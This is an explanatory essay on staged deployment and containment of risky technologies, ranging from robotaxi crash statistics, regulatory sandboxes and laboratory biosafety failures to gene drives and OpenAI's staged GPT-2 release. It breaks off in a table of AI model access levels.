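Part of Waymo's safety advantage may come from the limits on its deployment. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of crashes involving human drivers, and slower crashes are usually less severe. The average human driver is also an easy comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The results also don't cover driving in snow, because none of Waymo's cities gets much of it.

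Deaths are so rare that even this much driving cannot show whether driverless cars cause more or fewer of them than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, that test-driving alone could not demonstrate that driverless cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough mileage to judge its effect on deaths.

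### Moving to a new city

Crash records from one city are also a weak guide to crash rates in another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines the problem for an insurer who must set a price before the cars arrive. It uses 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, from June 2025 to April 2026. The rate ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin.

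Jang built a statistical model that gives more weight to experience from cities with similar roads, population and crash history. For Miami, which resembles San Francisco more than it does Waymo's other three cities, the model predicts between 0.045 and 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. The middle of that range, 0.68, is lower than the actual rate in any of the four cities, so the wide range is more credible than its middle value.

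Some driving in the new city narrows the estimate quickly. If Waymo drove a million miles in Miami without a crash, Jang's central estimate would fall to 0.30, and three crashes would raise it to 2.13. Giving more weight to similar cities predicted crashes no better than treating all cities alike, though simulations suggested that Jang would need data from about a dozen cities to detect an advantage from this weighting. These results support opening on a small scale in each new city, even for a company with an excellent record elsewhere.

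### The Cruise collision

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company at the time, shows how much a trial on public roads depends on what its operator discloses. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Later that month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

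On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information about its technology. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

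The fault was in what the car did after a crash, in a situation that nobody had planned for, and an average crash rate would not have revealed it. Because Cruise operated by permit, the state could take all of its driverless cars off California's roads with one decision. But the state could not directly observe what had happened and relied on the company for much of the evidence.

The general crash data are no better, because companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, according to IIHS. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars between 2021 and 2024 but could not calculate a crash rate for the company. Only Waymo publishes the figures needed to calculate one, and the institute's president says the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

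### Misuse by people outside the trial

Adding users to a trial does not help if it still leaves out the people who would cause the harm. Vetting selects users who are unlikely to misuse a technology, so an absence of misuse among them is weak evidence about everybody else.

Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse a technology, and vetting keeps out 99 of every 100 such people. On average, a trial with 3,000 vetted users would then include 0.003 misusers, and a trial with 300,000 would include 0.3. Both would probably end without an incident, but open release to 100 million people would admit about 10,000 misusers. If the larger trial had no incidents, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the misuse rate among vetted users. The rate among the public would be ten times that limit.

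An organiser can hire people to attack the technology, as AI developers do before they widen access to a model beyond vetted users. Such tests can show that a kind of misuse is possible, but not how many people will attempt it or what other misuses they will think of.

A trial limited by place can reveal more about wide use than one limited to selected users, because a robotaxi on a public street meets everybody who happens to be there. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could disable driverless cars by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. A trial on a private track with invited passengers would probably not have revealed this.

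### Effects that appear only at scale

Some harms depend on how many units are in use at once, so they are absent or negligible in a small trial, even one that runs for years. For example, Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across a third of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped where they were, some of them in junctions, and the company suspended its service until the following evening.

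Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But cars sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding, and so many did so at once that a backlog built up. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone might have had to move particular cars first to clear the jam, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun an update that gives the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive.

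The number of possible interactions of this kind grows much faster than the fleet. Ten cars form 45 pairs that could get in each other's way, while 1,000 cars form 499,500, so a trial with 10 cars of an eventual 1,000 contains about one eleven-thousandth of the possible pairs. Millions of miles driven by a few cars would not make up for this, because the jam needs many cars in one place on the same bad day.

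Wide use can also change how people behave. If robotaxis become cheap and common, people may travel more. On Waymo's figures, each million robotaxi miles that replace human driving prevent about 3.1 injury crashes, and each million miles that nobody would otherwise have driven add about 0.67. Total injury crashes would rise only if the new miles outnumbered the replaced ones by more than about 4.6 to 1. Waymo puts the threshold at an 80% rise in total driving, but no single percentage is reliable, because the result depends on what the robotaxi trips replace. A limited service at today's prices gives little indication of how people would travel if robotaxis were everywhere.

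### Regulatory sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes are limited trials too, usually with a cap on customers, money or time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016. More than 70 jurisdictions had adopted them by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025).

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, is the best-known study of the British scheme. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms before and after entry with firms that had not entered. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The researchers argue that entering the sandbox reduces investors' uncertainty about a firm and the firm's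 uncertainty about regulation.

This is good evidence that sandboxes help young firms, but the study did not measure whether the firms' customers lost money, received bad advice or complained more often than other firms' customers. A firm can raise more capital and survive longer while selling a product that harms people. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow customers and compare them with similar people who bought from firms outside the scheme, but studies of this subject have mostly followed the firms.

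Such a study would be difficult because sandbox tests are small. Under the Australian caps of $10,000 a client and $5 million in total, a firm can serve 500 clients if each invests the maximum. A problem that affected one client in 100 would almost certainly appear in a test of that size, but one that affected a client in 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of appearing. Even if no clients were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 167 by the rule of three, or 6,000 people among a million later customers. Some financial harms also take longer than the scheme's 24 months to appear, such as a pension product that fails when its owners retire.

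The sandboxes that the EU AI Act requires may involve even less testing. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Article 57 deadline for setting them up from August 2026 to August 2027. Participation is voluntary. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish between firms that want only legal guidance, for example on whether the Act classes their system as high-risk, and firms that also want experts to test the system for accuracy, bias and security. Guidance alone provides no new evidence about how a system behaves.

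Firms in an EU sandbox remain liable for damage they cause to others, though authorities may not fine them under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. National authorities must also report each year under the Act on their sandboxes, including any incidents. If they also published the number of people who used each system, researchers could calculate rates of harm, which they can do from the crash reports only for Waymo.

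In the United States, the states have moved first. Utah has offered AI companies temporary relief from some state rules since 2024. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain licences if they report regularly on performance, risk reduction and consumer feedback. The federal government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to set up their own sandboxes.

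## How well has containment held in biology?

A small trial protects everyone outside it only if the technology stays inside. Biologists have the longest experience with containment. Laboratories have grown dangerous microbes for more than a century, and since the 1970s they have also had to confine genetically engineered organisms.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Several colleagues feared that the altered bacteria could infect laboratory workers and perhaps give them cancer, and Berg postponed the last step of the experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of Europe's part in the debate, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily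 where Berg and about 80 others argued over the hazards.

Nobody could predict what the new combinations of DNA would do. According to *Trust in Science*, scientists worried most about genes for antibiotic resistance, genes for bacterial toxins and sequences from viruses that cause cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of the American debate, calls this a voluntary moratorium, since no law backed it.

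In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with conditions. They agreed that every experiment should include containment in its design and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They set out four levels, from minimal, for experiments with hazards they could assess and expected to be small, to high, for experiments that might produce a severe disease or disrupt an ecosystem. A few experiments remained off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because the participants thought no existing precaution was good enough.

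The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Researchers with NIH funding had to follow them, and private companies did so voluntarily.

The NIH soon began to relax the rules. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then tested the worst case by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria either failed to infect the mice or did so far less readily than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its guidelines in 1978 and exempted most routine work with K-12 in the early 1980s.

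This is the clearest example of staged release working as intended, because regulators started with strict limits, paid for tests of the feared harm and eased the limits when the results came in. But it is weak evidence that the barriers worked. Nobody has traced an outbreak to these experiments, but the organisms turned out to be mostly harmless, so some could have escaped without anyone noticing.

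### Physical and biological barriers

The four biosafety levels used for physical containment come from a manual by American agencies, and many other countries have copied or adapted it. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below it and adds more.

| Level | Typical organism | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, handwashing, no eating or drinking |
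| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that splashes or makes a mist |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, the SARS virus | All open work in cabinets; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets with built-in gloves; a shower on leaving; treatment of all waste |

The containment level depends mainly on the organism. Britain sorts microbes into four hazard groups by their effects on healthy people, according to *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), a news release from HSE, the country's workplace safety regulator. Group 2 microbes can cause disease but are unlikely to spread to the community, and doctors can usually treat or prevent the disease. Group 4 microbes cause severe disease, are likely to spread and usually have no treatment.

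Biological containment alters the organism so that it dies or stops reproducing if it gets out. The 1976 guidelines required that, for certain experiments, fewer than 1 in 100 million of the bacteria or their added genes should survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first strain to qualify. It needed nutrients that are scarce in nature, and bile salts in the gut killed it.

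Bacteria engineered to depend on a nutrient can escape this control by finding the nutrient in their surroundings or by mutating until they no longer need it. In 2015 two groups, at Harvard and Yale, made *E. coli* depend on an amino acid that does not exist in nature. They first changed the meaning of one three-letter "word" in the bacterium's genetic code, so that the cell would insert the synthetic amino acid wherever that word appeared. They then put the word into genes that the cell needs to survive. Without the synthetic amino acid, the cell cannot finish the proteins those genes encode, so it stops growing.

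Rovner and colleagues at Yale reported in *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids* that none of about 100 billion cells of their best strain escaped in 7 days on plates or 20 days in liquid. By the rule of three, the escape rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 billion, which is over 300 times lower than the NIH standard allows.

Even that rate allows many escapes at industrial scale. A 10,000-litre tank with a billion cells per millilitre holds 10^16 cells. Up to 100 million of them could overcome the barrier under the NIH standard, and up to 300,000 at the Yale upper limit. Those cells would still have to get out of the tank and compete with wild bacteria, but their potential number is one reason to keep physical barriers as well.

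### What laboratories report

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest recent count of containment failures. The team searched a database of medical papers and three collections of biosafety reports, in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental pathogen escapes. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections.

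Organisms in the second of the four risk groups caused 81% of the infections, and the most dangerous group caused 1%. Stricter rules may explain some of this difference, but far fewer people also work with the most dangerous organisms. The review has no count of workers or hours, so it cannot give infection rates.

The 16 escapes vary widely in scale. In one, staff at the NIH found forgotten smallpox vials in a cold store in 2014, and nobody was infected. In another, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019 and released *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 10,528 infections to that release. They do not count an American outbreak of *Salmonella* from teaching and clinical laboratories as an escape, although it also infected children who lived with the students or staff. The reports did not separate the children from the laboratory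 cases.

The review includes only what laboratories chose to publish, so it may have found only a small share of cases. Seven of the 16 escapes were in the United States, possibly because American laboratories fail more often, are more numerous or report more. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that no previous list is complete, partly because the case studies rely on people reporting their own accidents. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) extended the search to 2024 in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* and found 712 infections. Three more years are unlikely to account for an increase that large, so the total probably depends heavily on how reviewers search.

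Compulsory reporting gives a better idea of how often a breach leads to harm. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports that American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. About 10,600 people had approval to work with these agents in 2010. If that number was steady, there was roughly one infection for every 6,800 years of work. But laboratories can report only the breaches they notice, so this rate is a minimum.

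*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused cases in the community and 29 caused deaths. These proportions are far higher than in the American reports, probably because a leak that infects nobody rarely becomes a published case.

The possible leaks with the most serious consequences are also the hardest to confirm. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. A virus that had been circulating for 27 years would have changed much more, so most researchers now think it came from a frozen sample released in a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. For COVID-19, a WHO advisory group considers spillover from animals the best-supported explanation, but it could not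 rule out a laboratory accident because it did not receive all the information it had requested.

### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007 a laboratory at Pirbright in Surrey confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a nearby farm. The virus rarely infects people but spreads very easily among cattle, sheep and pigs. The strain had probably come from the Pirbright site itself, which the government's Institute for Animal Health shared with the vaccine manufacturer Merial and a smaller company, Stabilitech.

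*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) found no major fault in the high-containment laboratories, where the negative air pressure and filters worked. The weak point was the liquid waste. Merial, which had recently grown 12,000 litres of the virus, treated its waste with chemicals before releasing it into a drain. The drain led to a second treatment plant, where caustic soda was meant to kill any surviving virus.

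Inspectors knew that live virus might enter the drain, so they counted the pipe as part of the highest level of containment. The pipe was old, and the institute, Merial and the government had discussed replacing it for several years without finding the money. HSE found cracks, tree roots growing through the pipework and unsealed manholes. It concluded that waste water probably leaked into the soil and that heavy rain in July may have made this worse. It also concluded that construction vehicles probably carried contaminated soil along a road past the first infected farm.

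Communication had also failed. Merial's site director accepted that the waste probably contained live virus, but the institute's safety officer seemed not to know this. The government department that licensed and inspected the site also funded about 65% of the institute's work there, which Spratt saw as a possible conflict of interest.

Nobody has proved this sequence of events. Spratt called it the most likely explanation but could not establish whether the virus came from Merial or the institute. Their two strains were almost identical, and the outbreak virus differed from Merial's by five letters of genetic code and from the institute's by six.

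Officials banned the movement of livestock across Great Britain within hours of the first confirmed case of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007, and killed the animals on infected farms. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review for the government, attributes the limited spread to the ban and the low density of livestock in the area. The chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but four days later tests confirmed a new case outside the zone where officials had been looking.

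Genetic sequencing helped to explain the gap. *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* (Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2008) compared the complete genomes of viruses from each farm. The new virus differed from the first farm's by nine letters, whereas viruses in the 2001 epidemic had changed by an average of 4.5 letters between farms. The researchers therefore predicted that at least one infected farm had been missed. Blood tests on sheep then revealed a farm where the disease had been present for two to five weeks. The mutations shared by all the farm viruses also indicated that a second escape was very unlikely. Most of the researchers worked at the Institute for Animal Health, which was under suspicion, but an independent laboratory sequenced the strains for Spratt's review.

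The outbreak reached eight farms. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues put the losses at £200 million and the number of animals killed at 1,578.

On 19 November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial released live virus into the drains, a failure much like the first. The government had required improvements to the pipes before it would renew Merial's licence, and Anderson reports that this time the drains contained the leak.

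### SARS after the epidemic

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, and many laboratories kept samples of the virus. Over the next nine months, six laboratory workers in three cities caught it.

The first was a doctoral student in Singapore studying West Nile virus. CDC's *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection* reports that his samples also contained the SARS virus and that he handled a contaminated one three days before he fell ill. The laboratory had mixed up its materials, so he did not know he was working with SARS. In December 2003, a scientist at a biosafety level 4 laboratory in Taiwan found a leaking waste bag. He was in a hurry to travel to a conference and cleaned up the spill without proper disinfection or protective equipment.

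The Beijing infections appear to have begun with virus that staff believed they had inactivated. According to Infection Control Today, the WHO found that researchers at the National Institute of Virology had treated the virus in a level 3 laboratory and then used it in an ordinary one. The infected workers had all been there at the time. The WHO called for more work to verify the inactivation method and did not rule out other causes.

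At Pirbright and probably in Beijing, a virus left the strictest area because people relied on a treatment that nobody had properly checked. Better air filters would not have prevented this error, which has also occurred elsewhere. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus, which paralysed 164 people and killed 10. In 2015 investigators found that an American military laboratory had sent out live anthrax after failing to kill the spores.

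Officials in Singapore traced 84 contacts of the student, and the WHO traced 74 contacts in Taiwan. None became ill. In Beijing, one student infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five other people. Three other laboratory workers were also infected, two of whom were identified only later, bringing the outbreak to 11 cases. China quarantined 747 people, and CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) reports no new cases after 29 April.

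Only one of the six workers infected with SARS passed the virus on. A quick response helped, as did the biology of SARS. Patients are most infectious once they are seriously ill and often already in hospital, so contact tracers had time to act. The 1977 influenza virus spread too quickly for contact tracing, and its descendants circulated for more than 30 years.

### Many laboratories

Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up when many laboratories do the same work. Suppose each of 40 sites has a 0.5% chance of a breach each year. The chance that one site avoids a breach for a year is 0.995, so the chance that all 40 avoid one for two years is 0.995^80, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one breach. The table shows how this changes with the number of sites and their reliability.

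| Number of sites | Chance of a breach in two years, at 0.5% per site each year | At 0.1% per site each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 400 | 98% | 55% |

These rates are illustrative because the records are too incomplete to calculate real ones, but the numbers of sites are realistic. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011, and 1,362 level 3 laboratories in the United States alone in 2008.

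A breach does not always start an outbreak. If one in six did, as with the workers infected with SARS, the chance of an outbreak from 40 sites over two years would be about 6.5%, compared with 33% if every breach did. Six cases are far too few to establish that rate, and the rate would be higher for influenza and lower for anthrax, which hardly ever spreads between people.

The calculation also assumes that sites fail independently. If all 40 used the same faulty inactivation method, breaches would tend to happen in the same years, so there would be more years with none and more with several. Doing the work at fewer sites reduces the total risk only if the remaining sites do not become riskier as they take on more of it. Pirbright was the only site in Britain licensed to handle live foot-and-mouth virus, and its mixture of small experiments and industrial production was part of the problem.

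### Genetically modified crops

Crops grow in open fields, so they are much harder to contain than microbes. Wind and insects carry pollen, seeds survive in the soil, and farmers share machinery and grain stores.

The European Union regulates laboratories and fields separately. Its 2009 directive on contained use sorts work with genetically modified microorganisms into four risk classes and sets containment measures for each, as the scientists at Asilomar had proposed. Its 2001 directive on deliberate release covers planting. A developer moves from the laboratory or greenhouse to small field trials and then to larger ones, and can take each step only if results from the previous one indicate that the next is safe. Selling the crop requires a separate approval, which must be renewed after at most ten years.

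*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, identified six known releases of unauthorised crops into food, animal feed or crops meant for them. In the first, in 2000, StarLink maize turned up in taco shells, although regulators had approved it only for animals because they could not rule out that it caused allergies. The GAO found no evidence that any of the six releases had harmed people or animals, but several cost farmers export sales. It also found that developers, rather than inspectors, had detected most violations of the rules for field trials, and that nobody knew the total number of releases into the environment.

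The most expensive of the six cases involved no demonstrated harm from the escaped crop. Bayer had inherited LL601, a herbicide-resistant rice whose field trials ended in 2001. In 2006 tests found traces of it in American long-grain rice, and investigators never established how it got there. Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and the EU demanded tests. American regulators examined LL601 and approved it in November 2006, three months after announcing the leak. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

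In *The GM Contamination Register* (2014), Price and Cotter counted 396 such incidents in 63 countries between 1997 and 2013. About a third involved rice, although no country was growing modified rice commercially, and most of those came from two leaks, one of them LL601. Price and Cotter worked for GeneWatch UK and Greenpeace, which ran the register and campaigned against these crops. The register adds an incident when somebody reports a positive test, so one leak can appear many times as different countries find it, and a leak in a country that never tests does not appear. The register therefore cannot give a rate of escape, and it does not measure harm.

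Some escaped plants also establish themselves. In 2003 the company Scotts grew creeping bentgrass, a herbicide-resistant lawn grass, on test fields in Oregon. Environmental Protection Agency researchers found that its pollen fertilised other plants up to 21 kilometres away. Farmers and officials have been trying to remove the grass from irrigation ditches ever since. It has done no known harm to human health, but it resists the most convenient herbicide, so removing it is slow and expensive.

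The lack of evidence of health damage is only partly reassuring, because few people have looked for such damage in the general population. If traces of a crop were in everybody's food, there would also be no unexposed group for comparison. The better reason for confidence is that regulators assessed several of the leaked crops separately and found them no more dangerous than ordinary varieties.

### Gene drives

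Containment is harder still when an organism's altered genes can spread through a wild population by themselves. A parent normally passes each of its gene variants to half of its offspring, but a gene drive increases that share. The usual design carries instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive. Researchers hope to use drives to reduce mosquito populations or make mosquitoes unable to transmit malaria.

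Suppose 95% of a carrier's offspring inherit a gene drive and carriers have 10% fewer offspring than other mosquitoes. In a stable population each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average, so a carrier leaves 1.8, of which 1.71 carry the drive. An ordinary gene that reduced offspring by the same amount would pass to only 0.9 and gradually disappear. The drive's frequency multiplies by about 1.71 in each generation while it is rare, so it could go from one mosquito in 10,000 to about one in ten in 13 generations.

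A single escaped carrier might leave no lasting line, because its few offspring might all die by chance. If the number of surviving offspring varies randomly around the average, the line dies out about 30% of the time. With five escaped carriers, the chance that every line dies out falls to about 0.3%, so limiting the number of carriers gives little protection, as with a virus.

*Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* (Akbari et al., 2015) recommended that researchers use several independent kinds of confinement whenever possible. Locked doors and sealed cages are one kind. Researchers can also work where the species could not survive outdoors, for example by studying a tropical mosquito in a city with cold winters, or use a laboratory strain that cannot breed with wild relatives. They can also split the drive, so that the animals inherit its parts separately and it cannot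 keep spreading. Combining these measures gives more protection because the others still work if someone leaves a door open.

Some researchers thought resistance would make gene drives less dangerous, because mutations at the target site stop CRISPR from cutting there. Noble and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*, tested this with mathematical models based on laboratory data. In the models, resistance usually prevented a drive from reaching every animal, but even the weakest drives then available spread widely after the release of a few animals. They also spread to neighbouring populations that exchanged very few migrants. The models simplify the behaviour of wild animals, and testing them with a real release would risk the same kind of spread.

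*Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, recommended moving in phases from laboratory work to field research, then to staged releases and long-term monitoring. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify any release into the environment. But if Noble and colleagues are right, even a small field trial of a standard drive may amount to a full release. An island might be isolated enough for a trial, but a mosquito carried off by boat could spread the drive elsewhere.

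Gene drive developers can test modified organisms that cannot spread their genes. In 2019, in a village in Burkina Faso, the research group Target Malaria released modified male mosquitoes that were sterile and carried no drive. Such a trial can show whether modified mosquitoes survive and disperse, and whether residents accept them, but not how a drive would behave. Researchers have also designed drives that lose their parts one by one over the generations and then stop spreading, which would make a local trial possible if the design works as intended.

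### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image bacterium would have all of its main molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and scientists who study the subject expect it to take at least a decade.

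In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala and colleagues) that nobody should make a mirror cell, which is a cell built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Some of the scientists had worked towards making one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators would struggle to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and persist in soil and water.

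Some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left or right form, so a mirror bacterium might not starve even though most food has the wrong form for it. The scientists say researchers could also give it the ability to use common sugars. It is uncertain whether the bacterium could grow fast enough outside a laboratory to do serious harm, and some biologists think the danger is too speculative to justify restrictions now.

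The 38 scientists advised against relying on biological containment, including a dependence on synthetic nutrients like that of the Yale bacteria. Human error could defeat it, and anyone able to build a mirror bacterium with a safeguard could build another without one. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with such safeguards, without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be exceptionally dangerous. The recommendation does not cover mirror-image proteins and other molecules that cannot reproduce. Researchers can test part of the danger by exposing immune cells to these molecules one at a time.

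## How do AI developers release a model in stages?

AI developers can let outsiders use a model without giving them a copy, whereas a microbiologist has to send colleagues elsewhere a sample of an organism for them to study it. Developers can therefore widen access in small steps and reverse some of those steps later. In the first well-known staged release, in 2019, OpenAI instead let people download the model, one size at a time.

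### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The versions ranged from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion, and the larger ones tended to write more coherently. According to the company's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI delayed the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

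| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| February | The version with 124 million weights |
| May | The version with 355 million, and samples of text from all four versions |
| August | The version with 774 million |
| November | The version with 1.5 billion, and a program for detecting its text |

The delay gave OpenAI time to study each version before publishing the next. It also gave other people time to develop defences and become more sceptical of what they read.

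The samples OpenAI published in May let researchers prepare to detect text from the largest version six months before anyone could download it. A detector learns to recognise machine-written text from examples, and OpenAI found that detectors trained on a small version's text did worse on text from a larger one. A simple detector was right 88% of the time about text from the smallest version but only 74% about text from the largest, when guessing would be right half the time. The detector OpenAI published in November reached about 95%. People misusing the model could still make detection harder by fine-tuning it. In one test with an earlier detector, accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews.

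OpenAI also gave four universities and research centres early access to the larger versions. Some partners signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model, while others could generate text through a secure interface. Solaiman and colleagues point out that each additional partner makes a hack or leak more likely.

To test how believable GPT-2's text was, researchers at Cornell had it continue a *New York Times* article and showed readers the most readable results. About 66% found the text from the 355-million-parameter version credible. For the two largest versions, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was about 75%, similar to that for real *Times* articles. In a second study without hand-picking, credibility differed less between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. This suggested that releasing the largest version would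 add little to the risk of deception.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models produced text consistent with the ideology they had been trained on, so a propagandist could use GPT-2.

To check whether anyone was using it that way, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by the middle of May. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussions. It found a few explicit plans, but no sign of large-scale misuse or of anyone sharing clearly malicious code.

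Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result after talking to other researchers. In August 2019, two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI's restriction on the largest version therefore provided about six months of lead time. The company had also struggled to find out how far other groups had got, because researchers usually keep unfinished work private.

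OpenAI's monitoring found no significant move towards misuse, but this is weak evidence that staging prevented harm. Governments and skilled criminals rarely plan on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. The result does suggest that less skilled people were not about to misuse the model, but they might have left it alone even if OpenAI had published everything in February, because producing convincing text in bulk was still hard without close supervision. From August to November, when the Brown model was public, OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse. Three months is a short time, but this suggests that withholding the largest version made little difference.

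The release depended less on evidence of risk than it appeared to. OpenAI considered its findings at each step and said that examples of real misuse would affect the timing. But it found risks and benefits hard to weigh before publication and called for better frameworks for doing so. If evidence of harm had emerged in October, OpenAI could have withheld the last version but not recalled the three it had already released.

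### What each kind of access lets the developer control

When OpenAI introduced its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers. Approved users used the model through a website or an API, and companies needed OpenAI's permission for the applications they built on it. According to Shevlane, OpenAI had commercial reasons for this, but it also feared that people would use a freely available model to mass-produce disinformation.

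Solaiman arranges the options along a gradient with six levels. In her examples, the developer's control declines as outsiders become better able to study the system.

| Level | Example | What the developer can still do | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything, since nobody else has access | Whatever the developer chooses to publish |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | Stop before the next step | Whatever the earlier steps released |
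| Hosted | Midjourney | Monitor, filter, revoke and correct | The model's replies to their prompts |
| Cloud or API | GPT-3 | The same, and approve applications | The same on a larger scale, sometimes with fine-tuning |
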